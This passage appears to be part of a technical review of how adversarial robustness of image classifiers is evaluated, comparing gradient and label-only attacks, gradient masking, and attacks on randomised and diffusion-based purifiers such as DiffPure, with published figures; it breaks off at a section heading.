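| Gradient attack | Label-only attack | What follows for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model is not robust here. There is no sign of masking. |
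| Succeeds | Fails | The model is not robust here. The label-only attack was too weak to find the example. |
| Fails | Succeeds | The model is not robust here, and the gradient attack missed an example. |
| Fails | Fails | Neither attack found an example, but one may exist. |

Suppose a model classifies all of 100 test images correctly. The gradient attack breaks 40 of them. The label-only attack breaks 55, including 20 that the gradient attack misses, but it misses 5 that the gradient attack breaks. Together the attacks break 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. An evaluator who ran only the gradient attack would report 60%, and one who ran only the label-only attack would report 45%.

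Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The combined figure for N images is

(1/N) · Σₓ minₐ c(a, x).

It takes the best attack for each image and then averages over the images. Averaging first and then choosing the better attack would give 45% in the example, because that order ignores the 5 images that only the gradient attack broke.

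Equal totals can also hide failures of the gradient attack. If each attack broke 40 images but only 20 were the same, robust accuracy would be 60% under both, although the label-only attack had broken 20 images that the gradient attack missed. The combined robust accuracy would again be 40%. When such images turn up, Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether they have anything in common and working out why the white-box attack failed on them.

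### RayS and falsely robust models

Chen and Gu used RayS to test five CIFAR-10 defences published by other researchers. All five use some form of adversarial training, and none has a purifier. Two of the methods, standard adversarial training and TRADES, were well established. The other three were newer, and their designers had reported better results.

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and allowed up to 40,000 queries per image. The margin attack in the table is PGD with a different loss, which compares the true class with its strongest rival. The figures are robust accuracies, except in the second column:

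| Training method | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Margin attack, 100 steps | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
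| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

RayS was slightly weaker than PGD against the two established methods, as expected from the subset argument when the gradient attack is well run. It was much stronger against the three newer ones, by 17.6, 25.9 and 28.4 points. Adversarial interpolation had the highest robust accuracy under PGD, but under RayS all three newer methods ranked below the two established ones.

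Chen and Gu do not report which images each attack broke, but their totals show that RayS broke at least 284 images that PGD missed, out of 1,000 tested on the adversarial interpolation network. The network's robust accuracy is at most 46.9%, and it could be as low as about 31% if an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds.

The choice of label-only attack mattered a great deal. HopSkipJump did worse than PGD on sensible adversarial training and only 0.4 points better on feature scattering, so it would have given no sign of one of the three problems and only a slight sign of another.

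Poor gradients do not fully explain the gaps. Square Attack uses the margin loss but no gradients, so it should have beaten the margin attack if poor gradients were the only problem. Instead, it did about as well on all five networks. Chen and Gu observe that results varied with the choice of loss, and they partly blame the losses. Two images of cats might each have a 50% probability of "cat" and therefore the same cross-entropy loss. But if the first has a 49% probability of "dog" and the second spreads its other 50% evenly over nine classes, the first is probably much closer to a wrong label. RayS avoids this problem because it compares distances to the decision boundary.

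Changing the loss also closed much of the gap on feature scattering, where accuracy fell from 70.4% under PGD to 54.8% under the margin attack. These networks were less robust than they looked, as RayS found, but the results do not show how much of the overestimate came from masking and how much from a badly chosen loss.

### A small gap can hide a large error

Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, shows that the size of the gap between two attacks' results reveals little. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack, with perturbations limited to 0.031. They also tried a transfer attack, using adversarial examples computed on an adversarially trained network without the encoding, which lowered accuracy to 67%.

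The subset argument applies to any black-box attack, so these two numbers were already a sign that the white-box attack was weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cites them as evidence of shattered gradients, and its BPDA attack cut accuracy to 30%. The transfer attack had reduced accuracy by 13 points more than the designers' white-box attack, but the designers' accuracy estimate was at least 50 points too high.

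The same paper found that adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

Transfer attacks are especially likely to understate an error. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. A label-only attack measures the target's own boundary, but the adversarial example it finds can be much farther from the input than the closest one. With either attack, the gap between its result and the gradient attack's is a minimum estimate of what the gradient attack missed.

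### Gaps without masking

A label-only attack can also beat a gradient attack because the evaluator ran the gradient attack badly. Chen and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, while the basic iterative method (BIM) succeeded on 7.4%. BIM is nearly the same as PGD, but it starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby.

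That gap is weak evidence of masking. HopSkipJump left the network with 87.58% accuracy, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to the best white-box results on it. White-box attacks stronger than BIM had therefore done about as well as HopSkipJump. Athalye and colleagues also found no sign of obfuscated gradients when they examined the same training method on CIFAR-10.

Too few steps can produce a much larger error. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a defence that averages several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.01, using ten steps of PGD. The defence contains nothing that should mask gradients, and ordinary changes to the attack were enough to break it:

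| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by a different gradient attack | 5% |
| The second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

A good label-only attack would probably have beaten the original ten-step PGD. An evaluator who took that result as proof of gradient masking would have blamed the defence for a weakness in the PGD attack.

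The evaluator may also have left the purifier out of the gradient calculation. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied keeps only an image's strongest spatial frequencies, rebuilds the image from them and classifies the result. Its designers computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone and found that the purifier neutralised them. They claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels.

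Every step of that purifier is differentiable. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack through the whole defence, it succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network. An evaluator running a label-only attack cannot leave out the purifier by mistake, because every query passes through it. Label-only attacks are therefore useful for catching errors in an evaluator's code as well as gradient masking.

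When a label-only attack beats a gradient attack, the evaluator should strengthen the gradient attack before attributing the gap to gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and report that ten or more random starting points work well. If the improved attack then breaks the images that only the label-only attack had broken, the first gradient attack was too weak. If it still fails on them, masking becomes the more likely explanation, but the bound on robust accuracy is the same in either case.

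### When there is no gap

If the label-only attack breaks no new images, the gradients may be good, or both attacks may have missed adversarial examples that exist. For example, on sensible adversarial training, PGD left 60.1% accuracy and HopSkipJump left 66.6%. This looks normal because the gradient attack was stronger, but RayS, another label-only attack, then cut accuracy to 42.5%.

One example is ME-Net, a purifier that drops a large share of an image's pixels at random, estimates the missing values and passes the result to the classifier. Its designers tested it with the Boundary Attack, a score-based attack and PGD with identity BPDA, and concluded that it was robust. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the BPDA result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 35% accuracy for the plain version and 50% for one with adversarial training. When they added EOT with 40 runs per step, accuracy fell to 15%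 and 32%.

The Boundary Attack had not exposed ME-Net's weakness, and Tramèr and colleagues note that this attack does badly against randomised defences. ME-Net's randomisation had weakened both the Boundary Attack and the gradient attack, so their agreement was not independent evidence that ME-Net was robust.

Brendel and colleagues were more optimistic in 2017, when they called decision-based attacks immune to defences such as distillation and thought they could also prove much more robust to randomness than other attacks. The immunity claim holds for gradient masking that leaves the labels unchanged, but the prediction about randomness has held up less well. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including two of the Boundary Attack's three authors, wrote that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks.

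### The guidelines and their critics

Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators try at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack, such as the Boundary Attack, mainly to test for gradient masking. They want a hard-label attack as well as a score-based one because a defence can block score-based attacks just by thresholding its outputs, but is less likely to block a hard-label attack by accident.

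They also warn against treating their checklist as a test that a defence can pass. The items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, since some useless defences probably satisfy all of them, while some of the strongest, including that of Mądry and colleagues, do not.

Athalye and colleagues had earlier listed five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
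- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit does not increase the success rate.

Each of the five signs is a reason to distrust a robustness figure, but some researchers also took the absence of all five as proof that their gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs are not a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that the five might not cover every case. If they are right, a label-only attack that beats a gradient attack is still a warning, but the absence of such a gap does not show that the gradients are sound.

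Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed procedure is enough to evaluate a defence. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and weakened every one, although almost all had come with some adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". By that standard, a label-only attack with default settings is a useful check but does not replace an attack designed for the defence.

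Gradient-free methods played only a small part in Tramèr and colleagues' own results. Eleven of their thirteen final attacks relied on gradients throughout, often with a loss better suited to the defence. Against one of these defences, a classifier built from generative models, they first tried thousands of random changes per image, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. But the classifier was randomised and mislabelled even unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, so many of these successes were luck, and their final attack used PGD.

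Tramèr and colleagues call only one of their final attacks black-box, the one against k-Winners-Take-All. This defence keeps the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another and the gradient at any point is useful only very close to that point. The defence's designers had tested transfer attacks but no score-based or decision-based ones, and this was Tramèr and colleagues' biggest concern about the evaluation.

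Their attack averaged over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for the plain network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. They first describe the method as estimating gradients from the differences between nearby outputs, which would make it score-based, but their formula averages the network's own gradients, which would make it white-box.

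The thirteenth attack combined the two approaches. It targeted a detector that rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example takes too many steps. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to find a high-confidence adversarial example, then ran a binary search along the line back to the original. At each point they used only whether the image passed each check, much as HopSkipJump uses labels to find the decision boundary.

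## When the purifier is random

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both rely on a model always giving the same image the same label. A model with a random purifier such as DiffPure may not, so an image near the decision boundary is adversarial only with some probability. For any image x, p(x) denotes the chance that one query returns a wrong label.

On a deterministic model, p jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, but on a random one it rises gradually, and the natural counterpart of the boundary is the surface where p = 0.5. Each label from a random model is a single random draw, but both attacks treat it as the final answer.

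### How a lucky label misleads the Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack never resubmits an image it has accepted, so if a harmless image happens to get a wrong label, the attack accepts it and continues from it without detecting the error. A truly adversarial image that happens to get the correct label does less harm, because the attack loses only one good step.

Suppose a fault reverses 5% of labels at random in the earlier two-dimensional example. The step from (6, 8) to (5.17, 8.56) leads to a correctly classified point, so the attack should reject it. The attack accepts the step only if the labels after the sideways move and the inward move are both wrong, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. A run of 25,000 steps gives the attack many chances to make this kind of error.

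After that, the model correctly labels the current image and the images around it 95% of the time, so only about 5% of sideways steps appear to succeed. The attack is tuned for a success rate of about half, so it reduces δ, and it reduces ε because the inward moves fail too. Both step sizes shrink towards zero, which normally means the attack has converged, but here the run ends on an image that the model usually labels correctly.

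Purifier noise changes labels mostly near the boundary, so lucky labels are much more common there. At a point with p = 0.3, both tests return a wrong label about 9% of the time. The attack therefore drifts past the surface where p = 0.5 towards images that rarely fool the model. An evaluator who trusts the last accepted label will report adversarial examples that are too close to the original. Many of these examples will fail if they are checked again, and the evaluator may wrongly credit the purifier for those failures.

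### One wrong answer in a binary search

HopSkipJump's binary search takes about 18 halvings on CIFAR-10. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 18 are right is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. The chance that five searches in a row are free of errors is about 1%.

An early error can leave the search furthest from the boundary. Suppose the original image is at 0, the adversarial image at 1 and the boundary at 0.6. The first test, at 0.5, should return the correct label, and the search should continue between 0.5 and 1. If the label is wrong by chance, the search continues between 0 and 0.5, where there is no boundary. Without further errors, every later test returns the correct label, and the search converges to 0.5, a tenth of the line away from the boundary. In general, an error at the k-th halving can leave the search up to 1/2ᵏ of the line away.

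Even an error at the tenth halving can ruin the round. HopSkipJump next estimates the direction of the boundary from copies of the image, each displaced by 1/3,072 of the image's distance to the original. Nearly all of each displacement is parallel to the boundary, and the perpendicular part is typically only about 1/170,000 of the distance to the original. An error at the tenth halving can leave the image 1/1,024 of that distance away from the boundary, or 166 times the perpendicular part. The displaced copies then all get the same label, apart from random errors, so averaging them gives no information about the boundary.

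The direction estimate tolerates noise well if the image is on the boundary. With symmetric 5% flips, 95% of the labels add to the estimate and 5% subtract from it, so the signal falls to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of its former strength, while the random error stays about the same. For the same accuracy, the attack needs 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 times as many samples, or 123 directions instead of 100. At 10% flips, it needs 1.56 times as many.

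An obvious remedy is to submit each image three times and take the majority label. This cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7% and raises the chance of an error-free search from 40% to 88%, but it triples the number of queries, even in the direction estimate, where repetition is hardly necessary.

### How PopSkipJump measures the noise

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to models whose output labels vary randomly. It keeps HopSkipJump's rounds but replaces the binary search, and it takes more samples where the labels are noisier.

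The new search assumes that the probability of the true label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. Let x be the position on that line, with the adversarial image at 0 and the original at 1. Then

P(true label at x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(x − z)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ᵗ).

Here z is the centre of the curve, where both outcomes are equally likely, s is its steepness, and ε is the label noise that remains far from the boundary. With z = 0.4, s = 10 and ε = 0.05, the model gives the true label 50% of the time at 0.4, 93% at 0.5 and 95% at the original image. As s grows, the curve turns into a sharp boundary.

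The values of z, s and ε are unknown at the start. The attack first assigns equal probability to every combination of values on a grid, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each label. It chooses each query position to reveal as much as possible about the three values.

This lets the search recover from wrong labels. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be on either side of the midpoint, and 5% of labels are wrong. After one label, ordinary binary search permanently discards half the line. The Bayesian search gives that half a 5% chance of containing the boundary. A second label at the same point would raise that chance to 50% if it contradicted the first, or lower it to about 0.3% if it agreed.

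The next step is to decide how many directions to sample. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues approximate the expected cosine C between the estimated direction and the true one, for n samples in d dimensions, as

C ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1) / (nα²)).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ C² / (1 − C²) · (d − 1) / α².

The number α is the average strength of the signal in one label. For a sharp boundary with flips it is

α = (1 − 2ε) · √(2/π) · e^(−Δ² / (2β²)),

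where Δ is the image's distance from the boundary and β is the typical size of the displacements across it. (The published formula multiplies Δ by β, but the derivation requires dividing.)

With d = 3,072, n = 100 and no noise, an image exactly on the boundary gives C = 0.14. A 5% flip rate lowers C to 0.13, and increasing n to 123 restores it. Being off the boundary increases the number of samples needed far more. If Δ is three times β, the attack needs about 8,100 times as many samples for the same accuracy, so the boundary search has to come first.

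PopSkipJump calculates the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach on a deterministic model and takes enough samples, n, to match it. During the search, it recalculates n with the same formula after every ten queries and stops searching once n changes by ten or less.

As a third change, PopSkipJump uses larger displacements. HopSkipJump's are so small that, if p rises gradually, the images on either side of the boundary have almost the same chance of a wrong label. In that case α is proportional to β, so displacements ten times as large need only a hundredth as many samples. On MNIST, PopSkipJump moves the image by 28% of its distance to the original, compared with about 0.1% for HopSkipJump. The curvature of the boundary limits how large the displacements can be.

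The sample-size formula probably contributes least of the three. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked a deterministic model with up to five times as many HopSkipJump samples per round, the results for a given total number of queries hardly changed. They conclude that the formula is not essential to the attack's efficiency.

### PopSkipJump's results

The first test used 500 MNIST images and an ordinary network whose labels the researchers replaced at random. These are the median distances and the median numbers of queries:

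| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (14,270) | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) |
| 5% | 0.006 (17,856) | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) |
| 10% | 0.006 (17,931) | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) |

Replacing 5% of the labels nearly quadrupled HopSkipJump's distance, while PopSkipJump kept its accuracy with about 25% more queries. The Boundary Attack's median distance grew 34-fold with 5% noise. Taking the majority of three labels did not help, because a single step accepted by chance can ruin a run of thousands of steps.

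Unlike the symmetric flips in the calculations above, this noise replaced a label with one of the other nine at random. When it replaced a wrong label, the new label was the true one only one time in nine. Most errors therefore made correctly classified images look adversarial, the kind of error that harms the Boundary Attack most.

An attack on a random model may return an image slightly on the correct side of the boundary. Before measuring the distances in the table, the researchers therefore moved each returned image along the line through it and the original until the true and the wrong class were equally likely. This step used the model's true probabilities, which a real attacker would not have. They then divided the ℓ2 distance from the original by √d. The result measures the quality of the direction the attack found, but it does not show that the returned image reliably fools the model,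 since an image exactly on the boundary fools it only about half the time.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested four sources of randomness on MNIST and CIFAR-10: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network; Gaussian noise added to the input; random cropping and resizing; and labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. The first three have served as defences. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance under all four, even at high noise levels, was about the same as HopSkipJump's on the underlying deterministic network. The researchers conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness against decision-based attacks. However, the defences greatly increase the number of queries the attacks need, which at high noise levels could reach a million for one image.

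### Models that vote before they answer

Chen and colleagues had earlier tested HopSkipJump on a random defence called region-based classification. This defence picks many random points in a small cube around the input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. On MNIST, the attack became unstable because labels near the boundary still varied and the binary search could not locate the boundary exactly. They fixed this by stopping the search once it had narrowed the boundary's position to within 1% of the line being searched, which takes seven halvings instead of about 15.

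After 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and on 93% at an ℓ2 limit of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box BPDA attack designed for this kind of defence. Chen and colleagues concluded that stochastic gradients do not hinder their attack.

How much randomness reaches the attacker depends on how the defense produces its label. A defense that takes a vote removes most of the randomness before it returns a label. If the individual points are right 80% of the time, a majority vote of 101 of them is almost never wrong, so the labels vary only very close to the decision boundary. DiffPure returns the label from a single run, so all of its randomness reaches the attacker.

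### Does the reply extend to diffusion purifiers?

According to the 2019 evaluation guidelines, the most common type of model to defeat gradient-free attacks is a randomised one, though stronger attacks might change this. PopSkipJump is a gradient-free attack that defeats the randomised defences it was built for, but none of its four tests used a diffusion purifier. The closest test added Gaussian noise to the input. DiffPure also does this, but it usually adds more noise at every denoising step.

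DiffPure's noise can be several times larger than the attacker's change. The chance of a wrong label may then rise slowly across the allowed range, which makes s small and the number of samples large.

PopSkipJump also looks for the point where p = 0.5. Suppose the worst allowed change to an image raises its chance of a wrong label from 5% to 40%. PopSkipJump would place the boundary outside the limit, and an evaluator would count the image as robust, even though the change makes errors eight times as likely. The attack also minimises ℓ2 distance, while papers on diffusion purifiers often use an ℓ∞ limit.

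The computation needed for each query is probably the greatest obstacle. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that a gradient attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 ImageNet-sized pictures. That is about 1.2 seconds of one card's time for each run and its gradient. Even if getting only a label took a third as long, a million queries would take one card more than four days per image. Most of PopSkipJump's queries can run in parallel, so more cards would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

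The method should still work in principle, because the S-shaped curve is a reasonable guess for a purifier that adds Gaussian noise. But with 10,000 queries per image, it could easily fail for lack of samples, and an evaluator would learn little about the purifier from that failure.

### The case for randomness as a defence

The operator of a commercial service may be content to make attacks expensive. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a purifier designed for this purpose. It consists of several small networks trained to undo adversarial changes. The purifier divides each incoming image into patches and sends each patch to a network chosen at random. This takes about as much computation as using a single network, however many are in the pool.

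Their argument concerns attackers who compare two nearby images. Suppose that moving the image a little changes the model's score by 0.002, but switching purifiers between the two queries changes it by about 0.05, which hides the smaller change. The attacker can average repeated queries, but needs about 25² = 625 repetitions just to reduce the random error to 0.002.

Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs. The bound grows with the square of ν, the largest difference between the outputs of any two purifiers. It gives only limited support for random purification as a defense, because it is a number of queries that is enough for the attack to converge, and the attack may need far fewer. The theorem applies to score-based attacks, and the paper extends it to decision-based ones only by analogy. By the same analysis, the attacker's estimates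 are correct on average for the pool as a whole, so adversarial examples remain and an attacker can find them with enough queries.

These are some of the accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after 2,500 queries. The limits were 8/255 for Square Attack and HopSkipJump, and an ℓ2 distance of 1 for the Boundary Attack:

| Defence | No attack | Square Attack | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
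| None | 94.8% | 0.9% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| DISCO, one fixed purifier | 86.3% | 2.1% | 66.0% | 81.7% |
| Random noise on the input | 77.1% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 67.8% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 67.3% | 84.2% | 84.0% |

The Square Attack results support the defenders. The attack broke nearly every image on the undefended network and on the fixed purifier, but few with PuriDefense. It was a standard version that did not average repeated queries, so the results show only that randomness stops an attacker who has not adapted to it and can make few queries.

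The decision-based results show much less. The undefended network kept 72.6% accuracy against HopSkipJump, and an attack that does so little damage without a defence can't be used to measure how much a defence adds. HopSkipJump did far better in Chen and colleagues' own test on another undefended CIFAR-10 network. PuriDefense scored slightly higher under HopSkipJump than with no attack, presumably by chance.

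Defenders can also concentrate the randomness near the decision boundary, where decision-based attacks need their information. Ordinary images are rarely near the boundary, but HopSkipJump sends most of its queries there. Suppose 2% of ordinary images are so close that the model is unsure, and the defender picks at random between the top two labels for any input that close. Accuracy on ordinary images falls by at most two percentage points, but nearly all the labels HopSkipJump uses to estimate a direction become random. Chen and colleagues note a related weakness, that a defender could limit queries near the boundary or answer "unknown" when confidence is low.

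An attacker can respond by using larger displacements that reach beyond the random zone, as PopSkipJump does. The defender can widen the zone, but then a larger share of ordinary images gets random answers.

### What counts as a success

On a random model, the success rate of an attack depends on how many times the evaluator submits the finished image and how many wrong labels are required. The table shows the chance that an image passes three such tests with ten queries, for different values of p:

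| Chance of a wrong label on one query | At least one of ten wrong | More than half wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% | Below 0.01% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% | 60% |

Counting an attack as successful if it gets even one wrong label makes sense when the attacker can keep trying, for example at a login screen that allows ten attempts. But this rule can also make any randomized model look broken. If an unaltered image gets a wrong label 5% of the time, ten queries have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Evaluators who use this rule need to query the unaltered images the same number of times.

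A majority rule suits a system that votes over several runs. Liu and colleagues point out that diffusion purifiers normally draw a single label for each input, whereas randomised smoothing, a defence with provable guarantees, classifies many noisy copies and takes the majority. An attack that raises p from 5% to 40% fails under a majority rule but would cause many errors in a system that runs its purifier once.

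Requiring nearly all labels to be wrong gives the strongest evidence of a break, and the attack on Xie and colleagues' random resizing met this requirement. But an attack's failure to meet it is weak evidence of robustness, because an image that fools the model 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing the test.

For a system that answers once, the most direct measure is the average of 1 − p over all the attacked images, where p is an image's chance of getting a wrong label. This average is the accuracy a user would experience. The evaluator has to estimate p from new queries made after the attack has finished, because the attack kept images when they got wrong labels, which biases the labels from the search. If an attack tries 1,000 images that each have a 5% chance of a wrong label, about 50 will look adversarial on the first query.

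### Fixing the random numbers

An evaluator who controls the model can remove the randomness by making the purifier use the same random numbers on every run. Each image then always gets the same label, and the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump work as designed. If an attack fails even then, randomness can't be the only reason. The attack may have too few queries or a programming error, or the purifier may remove the adversarial changes.

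Liu and colleagues used fixed random numbers to investigate why diffusion purifiers resist attacks. The usual explanation, which Nie and colleagues gave for DiffPure, is that the noise added at the start washes out the attacker's change. Liu and colleagues tested a purifier of the same design with a smaller diffusion model, known as DDPM, which also adds noise at every denoising step. On 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, they ran 20 steps of PGD and varied which random numbers the attacker knew:

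| Noise the attacker knew | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, averaging ten runs per step | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Robust accuracy fell by less than two points when the attacker knew only the purifier's initial noise, but by almost two thirds when the attacker knew all the noise. A second purifier, DDIM, adds noise only at the start, so an attacker who knows the initial noise knows all of it. With that knowledge, the attacker reduced DDIM's robust accuracy from 42.19% to 4.98%. This suggests that the initial noise does not simply wash out adversarial changes, because that effect should not depend on whether the attacker knows the noise values.

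Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attacks mainly because the attacker can't predict the noise, and that they remove adversarial changes poorly. For any one set of random numbers, a small change in the right direction increases the loss steeply. But the right direction differs from one set to the next, so the average direction that EOT follows is only a compromise.

Some of the apparent benefit of randomness would disappear if the attacker used more computation. With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, an attacker who knew none of the noise cut the DDPM purifier's accuracy to 41.02%. Averaging more runs also brought the attack closer to the direction that worked when the attacker knew all the noise, though with diminishing returns.

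One experiment tested whether any robustness would remain if the attacker knew the random numbers. The attacker averaged the gradients over 128 known sets of them, and the resulting change increased the loss much less than one aimed at a single set. The researchers take this as evidence that randomness provides some real robustness, because the attacker knew every possible draw and still found no direction that worked well for all of them. The evidence is limited, since the experiment used single-step FGSM on 128 images and measured loss, not accuracy. An iterative attack might find a change that works better across all the sets.

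A fixed-seed result does not measure the robust accuracy of a deployed purifier if the defender draws new random numbers for every query and keeps them secret. Attackers then lack the knowledge used to obtain the 16.80% result, and an adversarial example found with one set of random numbers may fail with the next.

*PurSAMERE* argues instead that a purifier should be deterministic, so that its measured accuracy does not depend on secret random numbers. Its purifier, which fixes its random numbers in advance, kept 69.08% accuracy when the attacker knew them, and the paper compares this with the 16.80% and 4.98% above. The comparison is uneven because the 69.08% was measured under identity BPDA. Du and colleagues' energy-based purifier also looked strong under that attack until they used exact gradients. A label-only attack would be a natural further test, because the same image always gets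 the same label, but both attacks in the paper's evaluation use gradients.

Fixed random numbers also affect comparisons between label-only and gradient attacks. Suppose HopSkipJump breaks 80% of images on a purifier with fixed random numbers, while PGD with EOT breaks 50% on the same purifier with new noise each time. The gap is not evidence of gradient masking, because the attacks were run against different models. If PGD also runs with the fixed random numbers and still breaks only 50%, it has missed adversarial examples that HopSkipJump found, and its gradients may be unreliable.

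## What evaluations of diffusion purifiers have found

Since 2022, DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen from about 71% to about 42% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The purifier stayed much the same while the attacks on it improved, and nearly all of the improvement came from white-box attacks. Under score-based and label-only attacks, DiffPure's accuracy has been 82% to 91%.

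### Better gradients, and a better way to use them

Nie and colleagues first tested DiffPure on 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. They ran AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint method and averaged over the purifier's noise. With DiffPure, one classifier kept 70.64% accuracy and a larger one kept 71.29%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure kept 40.93% under a perturbation limit of 4/255.

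Lee and Kim found two faults in this test. The adjoint method produced poor gradients, and AutoAttack made poor use of good ones. Correcting only one fault would have achieved little. With adjoint gradients, PGD left 74.38% accuracy, no better than AutoAttack with the same gradients. With gradients from a shortened copy of the denoising process, AutoAttack left 63.60% and PGD left 46.84%.

In a test with exact gradients in *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that DiffPure kept 62.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. They suggest that AutoAttack was weaker because it adjusts its step size according to how the loss is progressing, and a random purifier makes the loss fluctuate for other reasons. But Du and colleagues found almost no difference between PGD and APGD, the main gradient attack inside AutoAttack. Their APGD returned the image with the highest loss, so part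 of AutoAttack's weakness may come from which image it returns.

Other purifiers lost more accuracy than DiffPure. Lee and Kim used gradients from a shortened copy of the purification process to cut the accuracy of GDMP, a variant that steers the denoising towards the submitted image, to 24.06%, from 75.59% under BPDA. ADP, an earlier purifier that also removes noise in many small steps, fell from 66.91% to 33.48%. GDMP's guidance was meant to improve on DiffPure but seems to have weakened the purifier, presumably because an output held close to the input also keeps more of the attacker's change.

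### DiffAttack and the problem of lucky successes

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, attacked DiffPure by a different route. An ordinary attack measures its loss only at the classifier, and the gradient can fade or blow up on its way back through the purifier. DiffAttack adds a second loss inside the purifier. Write xₜ for the image at noise level t while the purifier is adding noise, and x′ₜ for the image at the same level while the purifier is removing it. The attack maximises

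L = L_class + λ · (average over t of d(xₜ, x′ₜ)),

where L_class is the usual classification loss, d is a distance and λ sets the balance. The second term pushes the denoised image off the path it should be retracing, and it supplies gradients from points much closer to the input.

DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 and 28.13% on ImageNet, under the same perturbation limits that Nie and colleagues had used. DiffPure had previously looked better than the best defences without diffusion, but it now looked much worse, since those defences kept about 65% on CIFAR-10 at the time.

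The 46.88% robust accuracy is probably too low. Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack and put each finished image through the purifier again. DiffPure's robust accuracy was then 55.49% with one new run per image, and 61.57% when they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 runs. They warn against counting an attack as successful as soon as the classifier gives one wrong label. Kang and colleagues may also have used a small sample. Every robust accuracy they report for DiffAttack on DiffPure is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests about 64 images and a standard error of roughly six percentage points.

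### Exact gradients

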